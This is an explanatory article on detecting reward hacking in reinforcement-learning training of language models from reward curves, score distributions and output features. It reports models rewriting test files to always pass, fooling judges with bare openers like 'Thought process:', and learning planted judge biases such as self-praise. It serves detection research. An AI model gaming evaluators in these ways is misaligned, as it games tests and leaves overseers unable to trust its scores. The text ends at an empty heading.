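# Detecting reward exploitation from score distributions and output features

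## What is reward exploitation, and what can training statistics show of it?

Reward exploitation, which most papers call reward hacking, occurs when a model in training earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task well. It is a risk in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model produces answers, receives scores for them and changes to score higher. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists recent cases from the largest AI laboratories, including models that flattered users, used the test data to complete machine-learning tasks, and wrote programs that override the code meant to check them. It also cites evidence that models that learn simple exploits go on to learn more complex ones.

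A training run produces many numbers. Engineers would like to use them to detect exploits early, without reading every output. How far they can do this depends on how the scores are produced and what the software logs.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. At each step, the training software draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes one or more answers to each. An evaluator scores each answer or, for longer tasks, each attempt. The answer or attempt and its score together make up a rollout. The software then adjusts the policy slightly to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

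A common version of this loop is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for the reasoning models that it presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train the first of them, R1-Zero, the company drew 32 questions per step and sampled 16 answers to each, which makes 512 rollouts, and repeated this for 10,400 steps. GRPO sets each score against the other scores for the same question:

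advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage determines how strongly the update favours or disfavours a rollout. A separate penalty discourages KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of an earlier copy of the model.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the most weight to a lone success on a hard prompt, whether that success is legitimate or an exploit. If eight of sixteen answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one answer earns 1, its advantage is about 3.9. If all sixteen earn the same score, the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *Kevin* (2025), an account of training models to write fast programs for graphics processors, reports that smaller models often copied the reference program they were supposed to improve on. Where the policy could not write a correct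 program of its own, the copy was probably the only rollout in its group with a positive reward, and the normalisation reinforced it disproportionately.

### Three kinds of evaluator, and an exploit of each

A reward model is a neural network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people, or another model standing in for them, would prefer. It gives each answer a single score. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher, a familiar weakness that leads policies to pad their answers (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs and balanced the lengths within them to avoid this bias. In one run, the reward still rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a series of programming contests, declined. The company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700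 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning.

Verifiers are programs that check an answer by rule, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on submitted code. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the test for it in another. A model can solve the puzzle honestly by combining the given numbers into an expression that equals the target, or it can exploit the scoring by rewriting the test file so that it always reports success. The researchers first trained a seven-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, about 1.2% of which contained exploits, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. By the end, it exploited the scoring on 96% of the problems. A smaller model changed the target to a number it could reach instead of changing the test.

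An LLM judge is a language model that receives the prompt and the answer, often with a reference solution or a list of criteria (a rubric), and returns a verdict. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an exploit when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct. On one multi-subject benchmark, the same judge marked "Thought process:" alone as correct 67% of the time.

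Outputs like these, which pass the evaluator but fail the intended task, are accepted errors. Any evaluator accepts a few by accident. Exploitation begins when training makes them more common because they are rewarded.

### The missing column

The evaluator's score is only a proxy reward. It stands in for the output's true quality, which the software doesn't log. In the cases above, other evidence revealed the exploit. DeepSeek had contest results to compare with the reward. Khalifa and colleagues chose arithmetic because a few lines of code can check whether an expression is right. This let them define an exploit exactly, as a rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. They note that for most tasks, computing the true reward is resource-intensive or impossible.

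Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the difficulty as an equation for LLM judges:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

The researchers define exploitation as a rise in the average bias term while the average true reward stays flat or falls. Training logs record only the sum of the two, so a rising average score could mean that the policy is getting better at the task, at pleasing the judge, or both. To separate the terms, the researchers introduced a known bias by having a second judge add half a point whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They also recorded the clean score separately, which isn't possible in ordinary training, and could see the proxy reward keep rising after the clean score had levelled off or begun to drop.

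The software records the prompts, the rollouts, the scores and any quantities it computes from them, though the level of detail varies considerably. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an open-source training library whose GRPO trainer reports the average answer length, the reward from each scoring function, the average reward, the average spread of rewards within a group, and the KL divergence. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for models that generate images and similar media, also includes the share of prompt groups in which every rollout got the same score. The documentation treats a persistently high share as a sign of either badly chosen difficulty or saturation, where scores gather at the highest value the evaluator can give.

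Such averages discard much of the evidence. A policy can have a mean reward of 0.5 because every answer scores near 0.5, or because half its answers score 0 and half score 1. Distinguishing these cases requires the individual scores, and most questions about content also require the text. A full record is large but feasible to keep. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems, with more than 19.3 million rollouts, and stored the rollouts, rewards and detected exploits for each step.

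Researchers also use such records to identify the onset of an exploit, the training step at which it becomes established, but they use different criteria. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the scoring. Wong and colleagues count a model as exploiting once exploiting answers outnumber correct ones, so a step with 30% exploits and 20% correct answers would meet their criterion but not the first. In the planted-bias experiments, onset is the point where the gap between proxy and clean scores and the frequency of the planted feature both pass set thresholds. It ranged from step 68 to step 478, depending on the bias and the task. A claim that a statistic gives early warning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition of onset it uses.

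### Five families of checks

An anomaly check is a statistic computed from the training record, with a threshold that triggers human review or further testing when crossed. The checks in use fall into five types.

- Reward over time: the check looks for sudden jumps or changes of slope in the average score.
- Shape of the score distribution: the check looks at all the scores from a step for saturation, for two separate peaks (bimodality) or for a long tail.
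- Length and formatting: the check follows countable features of the text, such as the number of words, headings or code comments.
- Position in embedding space: a neural network turns each output into a list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that similar texts lie close together, and the check looks for new clusters or for outputs far from the usual ones.
- Single-prompt outliers: the check compares a score with the other scores for the same prompt, or with what the policy earlier achieved on it.

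These statistics take little time or money to compute because the log already holds most of the data they need. Reading outputs, running a second judge or paying people for labels takes time or money for every rollout, but these methods examine the work itself.

Whether a training statistic is abnormal depends on the reference distribution, meaning the outputs or scores that the check treats as normal. An average of 900 words per answer is striking if the model averaged 200 before reinforcement learning, but not if it averaged 850. The reference usually comes from the model before reinforcement learning or from a run that the developers trust. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the distribution of outputs from the model after supervised training on example answers, before any training against the reward model. For each later output, the method computes a p-value,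 the probability that an output from the reference would lie at least as far from the centre of that distribution. It measures the severity of exploitation by the share of outputs with a p-value below a small level such as 0.01. If the p-values are well calibrated, about 1% of ordinary outputs also fall below that level.

All of this depends on exploits looking different from honest work in whatever the check measures. The statistics show only drift, a change in the distribution of a feature relative to the reference, and good training also produces drift. For example, R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its answers grew steadily longer. Length also jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum it allowed. A length check with the starting model as its reference would have raised an alarm even though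 the model was learning to reason.

At the other extreme, answers in the collapsed run of Zhao and colleagues shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) while the KL divergence surged, and almost any check would have caught it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case between the two. It traces the models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, "nerdy" personality. The habit did not appear as a spike in a training metric. Users complained of an overfamiliar manner, and a researcher asked for the two words to be included in the resulting investigation. It was only after a further increase in later models that the company compared training outputs containing the words with outputs for the same task that lacked them. The signal scored the outputs with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.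 The evidence was in the record, but finding it required knowing which words to count. When exploiting and honest outputs have the same distribution in everything logged, no statistic of the record can separate them.

### How to score a check

A check can be judged by its false-alarm rate, recall and precision. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Recall is the share of real exploits that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real exploits. If 100 of 1,000 rollouts are exploits, and a check flags 80 of them along with 45 of the 900 harmless rollouts, its recall is 80%, its false-alarm rate is 5%, and its precision is 64% (80 of 125 flags). If exploits were rarer, precision would be lower even with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

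Unlike those three figures, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the threshold lies. It is the probability that the check ranks a random exploit above a random harmless case, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ordering. AUROC is convenient for comparing checks, but it does not show how many false alarms an engineer would get at a particular threshold.

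Even a low false-alarm rate can leave many false alarms to review. Wong and colleagues used more compute-intensive monitors, namely LLM judges and probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations), and chose thresholds that gave a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data. Their training steps contain 256 rollouts each. If the rate carried over to training, such a threshold would flag about 13 rollouts per step in a run with no exploits, or about 5,000 over 400 steps. The number of false alarms also depends on whether a monitor judges individual rollouts or whole steps. A check on the average reward makes one judgment per step, so at the same 5% rate it would raise about 20 false alarms over those 400 steps.

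Recall is the hardest of these figures to establish because it requires a list of the real exploits, which the training record doesn't contain. Researchers get this list by planting the flaw themselves, as in the experiments with biased judges, or by choosing tasks where true correctness takes little computation to check, such as Countdown-Code.

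## Does a sudden rise in reward mean an exploit has been found?

A policy learns an exploit because it raises the average reward, but genuine improvement at the task raises it too. Standard statistical tests can show whether the average has changed by more than chance would explain, but not which of the two caused the change. How useful these tests are as a warning depends on whether exploits raise the reward more abruptly than genuine improvement does.

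### Detecting a change in the average

Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs devised the simplest test in the 1920s, for factory production. An inspector plots a measurement over time and investigates any point more than a set distance from the normal mean, usually three standard deviations. In a training run, the measurement is the batch mean, the average score of all rollouts in one step. Suppose the batch mean normally averages 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between steps. The upper limit is then 0.46.

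Because this limit judges each step separately, it is slow to register a small but lasting change. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence from successive steps:

new sum = max(0, old sum + batch mean − normal mean − allowance)

The sum starts at zero, and the test raises an alarm when the sum passes a chosen limit. Subtracting the allowance at every step brings the sum back to zero when the batch mean is only fluctuating. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends an allowance of half the shift that the test should detect, so an allowance of 0.01 suits a shift of 0.02, or one standard deviation in this example.

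Now suppose the batch mean rises from 0.40 by 0.0005 per step, with no noise. It reaches the three-sigma limit, 0.06 above the starting level, at step 120. CUSUM with an allowance of 0.01 and a limit of 0.10 triggers an alarm at step 40, when the batch mean is only 0.42. The sum stays at zero for the first 20 steps because the excess over 0.40 is no larger than the allowance. Step 21 then adds 0.0005, step 22 adds 0.0010, and so on, which brings the sum to 0.095 after step 39 and 0.105 after step 40.

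Noise makes the difference smaller than these figures suggest. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from step to step, about half of runs with this drift will produce at least one batch above 0.46 by step 50. CUSUM will usually raise its alarm somewhat before step 40. With these settings, the two tests would raise false alarms at similar rates on a flat curve, roughly once in 740 steps for the three-sigma limit and once in 930 for CUSUM.

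More seriously, the calculation doesn't depend on why the reward rose. A policy that really improves at the task by 0.0005 per step sets off the same alarm at the same step. That slope is normal and would take a policy from 0.40 to 0.90 in a thousand steps. A CUSUM that uses the starting mean as its reference will therefore eventually raise an alarm in almost any successful run, much as a length check would have done with R1-Zero.

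One remedy is to fit a trend to the curve and run the test on the deviations from it. If the slope then steepens from 0.0005 to 0.0015 per step, the test raises an alarm 24 steps after the change with the same allowance and limit. However, an exploit that grows at the same pace as the earlier learning no longer triggers an alarm. The fit also has to use only data from before the suspected change, because otherwise the trend line includes part of that change.

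The standard deviation must also account for some questions being much harder than others. If each of 512 rollouts had an independent 40% chance of earning 1 rather than 0, the batch mean would have a standard deviation of about 0.022. But in a run like R1-Zero's, the 512 rollouts are answers to only 32 questions. If the questions' success rates have a standard deviation of 0.3, the random selection of questions raises the standard deviation of the batch mean to about 0.056. The three-sigma limit is then 0.17 above the mean. If one question goes from never solved to always solved, the batch mean rises by only 0.03, which is far too little to cross that limit on its own.

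### Why some exploits produce a jump and others a drift

Whether an exploit causes a sudden jump in reward depends on how quickly it spreads through the rollouts. Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict when exploitation begins. In it, each training step shifts the log-odds of each behaviour, where the odds are the share of rollouts that show the behaviour divided by the share that don't. A simple version of this model explains the typical shape of the curve.

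A sudden rise in reward can come long after the policy found the exploit. Suppose each training step adds 0.1 to the log-odds that a rollout uses the exploit. The share of rollouts using it then takes 24 steps to grow from 1% to 10%, and another 44 to grow from 10% to 90%. If the exploit earns 1 where the policy would otherwise have earned 0, the average reward rises by 0.09 in the first period and by 0.80 in the second. The second rise looks like a sudden discovery on a chart, although the log-odds grew at a constant rate throughout. If each step adds only 0.004, the growth from 10% to 90% takes about 1,100 steps and looks gradual.

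An honest technique that begins as a rare success can spread along exactly the same curve. GRPO computes the advantage from the scores alone, and the simulator likewise weights correct and exploiting rollouts by their reward relative to the other rollouts for the same prompt. A steep rise is therefore a sign that the policy is copying something successful, whatever that is. (Pan and colleagues described abrupt shifts of a different sort in 2022, between models of increasing size rather than between the steps of one run.)

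### Planted biases and the rise they cause

The planted-bias environment of Wang and colleagues, called CHERRL, provides measured examples of both fast and slow growth. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a larger Qwen model served both as the clean judge and as the second judge, which added the half-point bonus. The researchers used two sets of tasks: VerInstruct, which tests whether answers follow detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which consists of health questions. They rewarded one of four features at a time, which makes eight combinations:

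- particular words, such as "empower" in one run and "feel free" in another
- a polite or reassuring tone at the end
- praise of the answer within the answer itself
- a fixed three-part format

Because the bonus is always 0.5 or nothing, the average gap between the proxy and clean scores is half the share of outputs that earn it. The criterion for onset requires this gap to reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, which means 16%, 20% or 24% of outputs earn the bonus. It also requires the feature to appear in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the outputs with near-maximal scores. The researchers averaged both quantities over five steps, tried all twelve pairs of thresholds, and took the most common result as the onset. The earliest and latest results give a range, which is narrower when an exploit takes over quickly than when it spreads gradually.

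Exploitation appeared in six of the eight combinations. For each of the six, the table gives the onset step, an odds ratio, and a detector's estimate of the onset.

| Task and rewarded feature | Onset (range) | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 |
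| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 |

No exploitation emerged for tone on VerInstruct or for format on HealthBench, and the proxy and clean scores stayed close together throughout. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to produce them by chance. A medical answer seldom has the required three-part form by chance, so the policy would not receive the bonus it needed to learn from. They think longer training might have changed the outcome, but they did not test this.

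The odds ratio compares the odds of the feature among successful answers (clean score above 0.5) with its odds among the rest, so a value above 1 means that the feature tends to accompany good work. Within each set of tasks, the policy discovered a bias earlier when the ratio was higher. The proposed explanation is that training on the task itself makes a feature more common if it accompanies good answers, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers at first, so ordinary learning discouraged it for hundreds of steps.

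The pattern rests on only six runs. The researchers repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the relationship held. Yet in both repeats, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word bias on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87) and a much later onset. Differences between the tasks or the features could account for this, but then the odds ratio alone does not predict when an exploit will appear. If the explanation is right, the earliest exploits could be harder to spot from the reward, because they accompany good work and appear while the policy is also improving at the task.

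Once an exploit had appeared, how fast it grew depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. In nearly all the runs, the share of outputs with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. The word bias on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, an increase of 0.1 per step in the log-odds. The format bias was the exception, taking 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, or about 0.004 per step. Changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference. When asked to produce each feature, the untrained policy succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the format.

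If these shares held for all outputs and each biased output earned the half-point bonus, the word bias would have added roughly 0.20 to the batch mean in 18 steps. That is ten standard deviations in the earlier example, and any sensible test on the average would detect it. The format bias would have added roughly 0.05 in 140 steps, or 0.00036 per step, which is slower than the drift in the worked example and easy to mistake for ordinary progress.

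The rise in reward also partly reflected real improvement in some of the runs. On the HealthBench test, the policy scored 42.8 before reinforcement learning and 47.4 after training on the clean score alone. The policies that learned to exploit the word and tone biases scored 44.4 and 43.2, which is below 47.4 but no worse than before training. The policy that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1. Comparing each policy only with its starting score would have missed the problem in two of these three cases.

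### Locating the onset from the log

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a detector could find the onset without the clean score. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent is a language model that examines a copy of the training log. The copy contains each rollout's step, prompt, output and proxy score, along with the task's rubrics. It omits the clean score, the bonus and anything else that would reveal the planted bias.

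The agent has four groups of tools. It can read particular steps and sample rollouts from them, check for known signs of exploitation, such as words that correlate with high scores, write and run its own Python programs, and record its hypotheses until it is ready to raise an alarm. When it succeeded, it worked roughly as a careful human investigator would. It compared early outputs with late ones, guessed what had changed, measured how common that feature was at several steps in between, and then examined the steps around the rise more closely. In the word-bias run on HealthBench, it found that answers had begun to end with "feel free" and tracked how often the phrase appeared.

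The researchers compared the agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, which received the same files and could write its own programs. They also tried a simpler monitor, a language model that read three rollouts, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. They ran this monitor both with and without the proxy scores. The table shows the sum of each detector's errors over the runs in which it raised an alarm.

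| Detector | Total error in steps | Error outside the onset ranges | Runs missed (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Simple monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 |
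| Simple monitor with scores | 300 | 255 | 3 |

The best version of the detection agent was off by 20 steps per run on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where it placed the onset 82 steps late but still within the range. In the other five runs, its average error was under 8 steps. Claude Code with the same underlying model did noticeably worse, which suggests that the agent's specialised tools and procedure helped. Claude Code's errors with other models came largely from single bad guesses. With Haiku, for example, it put the onset of self-praise on HealthBench 302 steps too early because it mistook longer answers for the exploit. The detection agent cost about five cents per run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus.

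The simple monitors' results are the most informative about whether reward reveals exploits. Neither monitor raised an alarm in three of the runs, and in the runs they did flag, the version with access to the scores was less accurate than the one without. The detection agent did better because it compared the text of different steps and counted what had changed. When it was limited to a few tool calls, it could make fewer comparisons, and its estimates in several runs fell near the end of training, when the exploit was obvious. In an early trial with an older model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last steps of the VerInstruct word run and reported an onset at step 631 instead of the correct step, 116.

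These errors don't measure how early the agent would detect an exploit during a live run, because it worked on complete logs and could use late outputs, where the exploit was unmistakable, to work out what to look for in earlier ones. All six test runs contained an exploit, and the researchers did not run the agent on the two quiet combinations, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. The agent also sometimes dated an exploit correctly but misdescribed it. On HealthBench, for instance, it attributed the word bias to growing length, even though it cited the right phrase as evidence. The comparison includes no CUSUM or other simple test on the average reward, so how much the agent improves on one is unknown.

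### Runs in which exploitation barely grew

CHERRL gives a bonus for features that a small model can produce on demand. Loopholes in programming tasks are often harder to find. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI describes a collection it built of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checks the same programs properly. Some exploits only require the program to contain a particular comment. A harder one requires altering the test inputs so that the verifier computes its expected answers from inputs the program can handle.

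The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations of the procedure. The models learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and the secure verifier's rewards widened by about 0.02 for every 0.10 that the policy gained in reward. Even that overstates the exploitation, because many of the programs that only the flawed verifier accepted were honest attempts with bugs that its weak tests missed. A CUSUM on the reward in such a run would raise an alarm about a rise that came mostly from honest improvement.

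The choice of model seems to matter a lot. EleutherAI trained models to imitate examples of 13 exploit types and then tested them on 13 others. When asked to find exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of the new ones. Without being asked, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%. EleutherAI speculates that this low rate explains the slow reinforcement-learning runs. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* that the larger models GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 reliably learned to exploit a varied set of flawed coding environments.

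Prime Intellect, a company that trains models with reinforcement learning, argues in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) that exploitation depends on training dynamics as well as on how well the developers specified the reward. The 325 runs of Deng and colleagues support this. Policies that exploited the scoring more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the point where half their rollouts were exploits. Policies tended to reach that point sooner with more rollouts per prompt, probably because they had more chances to find a rare exploit. Presenting easy problems before hard ones also led to an earlier onset than many other orders did.

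Onset varied even between runs with identical settings. The researchers ran each of eight recipes ten times and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The predictions were off by 24% on average. Each onset in CHERRL comes from a single run, so the exact steps would probably change if the runs were repeated, and differences of a few dozen steps between biases may mean little.

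Some evidence suggests that signals outside the reward curve can precede a rise in exploitation. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) questioned a coding model at intervals during training. The model became able to judge correctness near step 27, to predict what the tests would accept near step 47, and to describe exploits near step 103. Frequent exploitation began near step 164, about 40 steps after a combined score from these questions passed its threshold. The share of the model's programs that passed the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the share that were correct peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

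### Harmless causes of a jump

A sudden rise in reward can have several ordinary causes. Early in training, the most common is probably that the policy learns to present its answers in the form the evaluator expects. Deng and colleagues gave 0.5 points for a program that compiles and 3 more for one that passes the tests or gets through the loophole. If a fifth of the programs pass the tests throughout, but the share that compiles goes from 60% to 100%, the average reward rises from 0.90 to 1.10, although the policy has neither exploited anything nor become better at solving problems. Recording the parts of the reward separately, as the TRL library does for each scoring function, makes this kind of rise easy to recognise.

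Changes to the data or the settings leave a different trace. An easier batch of questions raises the average at once, and the effect disappears when harder questions return. A higher learning rate steepens the whole curve from the step at which it takes effect. Raising the limit on answer length, as DeepSeek did during the R1-Zero run, lets the policy finish answers that were previously cut off. Engineers can compare the dates of such changes with the date of the alarm, or score a fixed set of questions at regular intervals to remove the effect of differences between batches. A match in dates makes a harmless explanation more likely but does not prove it. Deng and colleagues found that the learning rate and the order of the prompts also influence when exploitation takes over, so the same adjustment could speed up both legitimate learning and an exploit.

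A real new skill is the hardest cause of a sudden rise to distinguish from an exploit. For example, the policy may learn to check its arithmetic or to handle a type of input that used to make its programs fail, and the improvement can then spread across many prompts within a few dozen steps. The logged rewards would look the same if the policy had learned to exploit the tests instead. The case studies from CHERRL suggest examining outputs from before the rise to establish what was normal, from during the rise to identify what became more common, and from after it to see whether the evaluator kept rewarding the new behavior. An investigator still has to judge, without help from the reward, whether that behavior is good work.

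## What do saturated, two-peaked or long-tailed scores reveal?

The individual scores behind an average may cluster at the maximum, form two peaks or stretch into a long tail. Reward exploitation and legitimate learning can both produce any of these shapes, so the shape helps detect exploitation only when we know something about what else could have caused it.

### Scores at the maximum

The simplest measure of saturation is the share of rollouts with the highest score the evaluator can give. With a pass/fail verifier, this share equals the average reward. How the passes are distributed across prompts is more informative. Suppose half of all rollouts pass. If the policy has an even chance on every prompt, almost every group of sixteen rollouts on the same prompt contains both passes and failures. If it always passes on half the prompts and never on the others, the average is still 0.5, but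 every group contains only passes or only failures.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures this as the share of prompts whose rollout scores have a variance above zero. Under pass/fail scoring, the variance is zero exactly when a prompt's rollouts all pass or all fail.

A group whose scores are all equal adds no reward signal to a GRPO update, since the numerator and denominator of its advantages are both zero. Standard software sets the advantage to zero by convention, and the version in *BV-Blend* (2026) gets the same result by adding a small constant to the denominator. As *ExTra* (2026) points out, only the KL penalty still acts on such a prompt, if the run uses one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated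 the update.

The learning signal weakens well before it disappears. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, without a KL penalty, the largest possible update from a pass/fail group is proportional to the group's standard deviation. This follows from the advantages, whose absolute values add up to 16 when eight of sixteen rollouts pass but only 7.7 when fifteen pass.

For this reason, von Csefalvay's guide for practitioners, *The post-training instrument cluster* (2026), calls the standard deviation within groups the most important metric in GRPO training. His sample code issues a warning when it falls below 0.05, and he writes that a sudden drop often means the model has found a shortcut.

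The standard deviation of pass/fail scores gives some reason to doubt that last claim. If a share p of a prompt's rollouts pass, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3 when 10% pass, 0.5 at 50%, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. An exploit that starts from a low pass rate will therefore raise the standard deviation first and lower it only after more than half of the rollouts pass, and a legitimate method that spreads equally fast will do the same.

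Once scores saturate, they no longer distinguish an exploit from a mastered task. The model in Countdown-Code exploited its tests on 96% of the problems. If every rollout has a 96% chance of passing, about 52% of groups of sixteen have no variance in their scores, whether the passes come from rewritten tests or correct arithmetic. Saturation also makes an exploit persist. An honest solution and an exploit both earn 1, so the reward doesn't push the policy back toward honest solutions.

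Logging all-pass and all-fail groups separately helps, because a single share of zero-variance groups combines them. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracks the share of problems on which every rollout fails and finds a correlation of −0.86 between this share and a model's relative performance across checkpoints. That share measures how hard the problems are for the policy, whereas an exploit would add to the all-pass share. Breaking the all-pass share down by difficulty may give a further hint, because rewriting a test works as well on a hard problem as on an easy one, while a policy that learns to solve the problems usually masters the easy ones first. But a training set that has become too easy will saturate at every difficulty level without any exploit.

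### Two peaks

Many judges and reward models give graded scores instead of a pass or a fail. If an exploit adds a bonus to otherwise ordinary scores, the rollouts that use it form a second hump in the score distribution, at higher scores than the first. The outputs in a hump may not resemble each other, since very different outputs can earn the same score.

*The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) describes one test for whether scores have more than one peak. It uses the cumulative curve, which gives the share of scores at or below each value. If the distribution has a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test finds the curve of this shape that is closest to the observed one, and the dip is the largest vertical gap between the two.

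The dip test checks whether a dip is large by comparing it with dips in samples from a uniform distribution, the single-peaked distribution that is hardest to tell from a two-peaked one in large samples. According to R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*, the software gets the p-value from a table or by simulation. A small p-value is evidence for at least two peaks.

The other method fits a two-component mixture, which assumes that each score comes from one of two normal distributions. It estimates five numbers: the two means, the two standard deviations, and the share of scores from the second distribution. The software starts with a guess for these numbers and calculates the probability that each score came from each distribution. It then re-estimates the numbers using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the values settle. The check raises an alarm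 if the mixture fits much better than a single normal distribution, even after a penalty for its three extra parameters.

A mixture fit can find components that overlap too much to form separate peaks, but it relies on each component being normally distributed. Two normal distributions fit a single skewed hump better than one does, so scores that bunch near the top of a scale can trigger a false alarm even without reward exploitation.

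A test that requires two peaks will miss exploits whose bonus is small relative to the spread of honest scores. Suppose honest scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an exploit adds a fixed bonus without changing anything else. The combined scores can have two peaks only if the bonus is more than two standard deviations, which is 0.4 here. A bonus of 0.3 therefore never produces two peaks, whatever share of outputs earns it.

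A bonus of 0.5 can, but only for some shares. Let r be the bonus divided by twice the standard deviation, and let q be the share of outputs that use the exploit. Two peaks exist only if r is above 1 and

|ln(q / (1 − q))| < 2r√(r² − 1) + 2 ln(r − √(r² − 1))

With a bonus of 0.5, r is 1.25 and the right-hand side is about 0.49, so the condition holds only for shares between about 38% and 62%. The check misses the exploit below that range, while it is spreading, and above it, after it has taken over.

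| Share of outputs using the exploit | Rise in average score | Standard deviation of scores | Two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.20 | no |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.25 | no |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.30 | no |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.32 | yes |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.30 | no |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.25 | no |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.20 | no |

An exploit can pass through this window quickly. The fastest-growing bias in the CHERRL experiments gained 0.1 in log-odds per step, which would take the share from 38% to 62% in about ten steps. Onset in those experiments required only 16% to 24% of outputs to earn the bonus, so with these score distributions the second peak would appear after onset.

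Even inside the window, the test needs a lot of data. When exactly half the outputs use the exploit, the valley between the peaks is only 13% lower than the peaks, and the true dip is roughly 0.004. In a step with 512 independent rollouts, chance alone moves the middle of the cumulative curve by about 0.02. Maechler's R software for the test includes an example with two groups of 50 points whose centres are three standard deviations apart, and the result is usually not significant even though the centres are further apart than in this case.

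The average and standard deviation both react earlier than the dip test. At 10% adoption, the standard deviation has risen from 0.20 to 0.25, while its sampling error with 512 independent scores is only about 0.006. But it falls again as adoption becomes complete, so a check of a single late step would find a normal spread around a higher average. The dip test helps show how the average rose. If a step has two clear peaks, some outputs gained a lot rather than all of them gaining a little, but a legitimate technique that either works or fails would produce the same pattern.

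A mixture of easy and hard prompts can also create two peaks without any change in the policy. Subtracting each group's mean from its scores removes this effect. But it also hides an exploit that every rollout in a group uses, because the bonus becomes part of the mean.

Neither method is useful for pass/fail scores, which can take only two values. For these scores, the dip is half the smaller of the two shares. If 40% of rollouts pass, the dip is 0.2, fifty times the dip in the worked example, but it reflects only the pass rate. Maechler's first example has only four scores, two 0s and two 1s, and gives a p-value of zero. Exploiting a verifier adds wrong answers that the verifier accepts to the existing peak at 1 and doesn't create a new peak.

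### A collapse that looked like diversity

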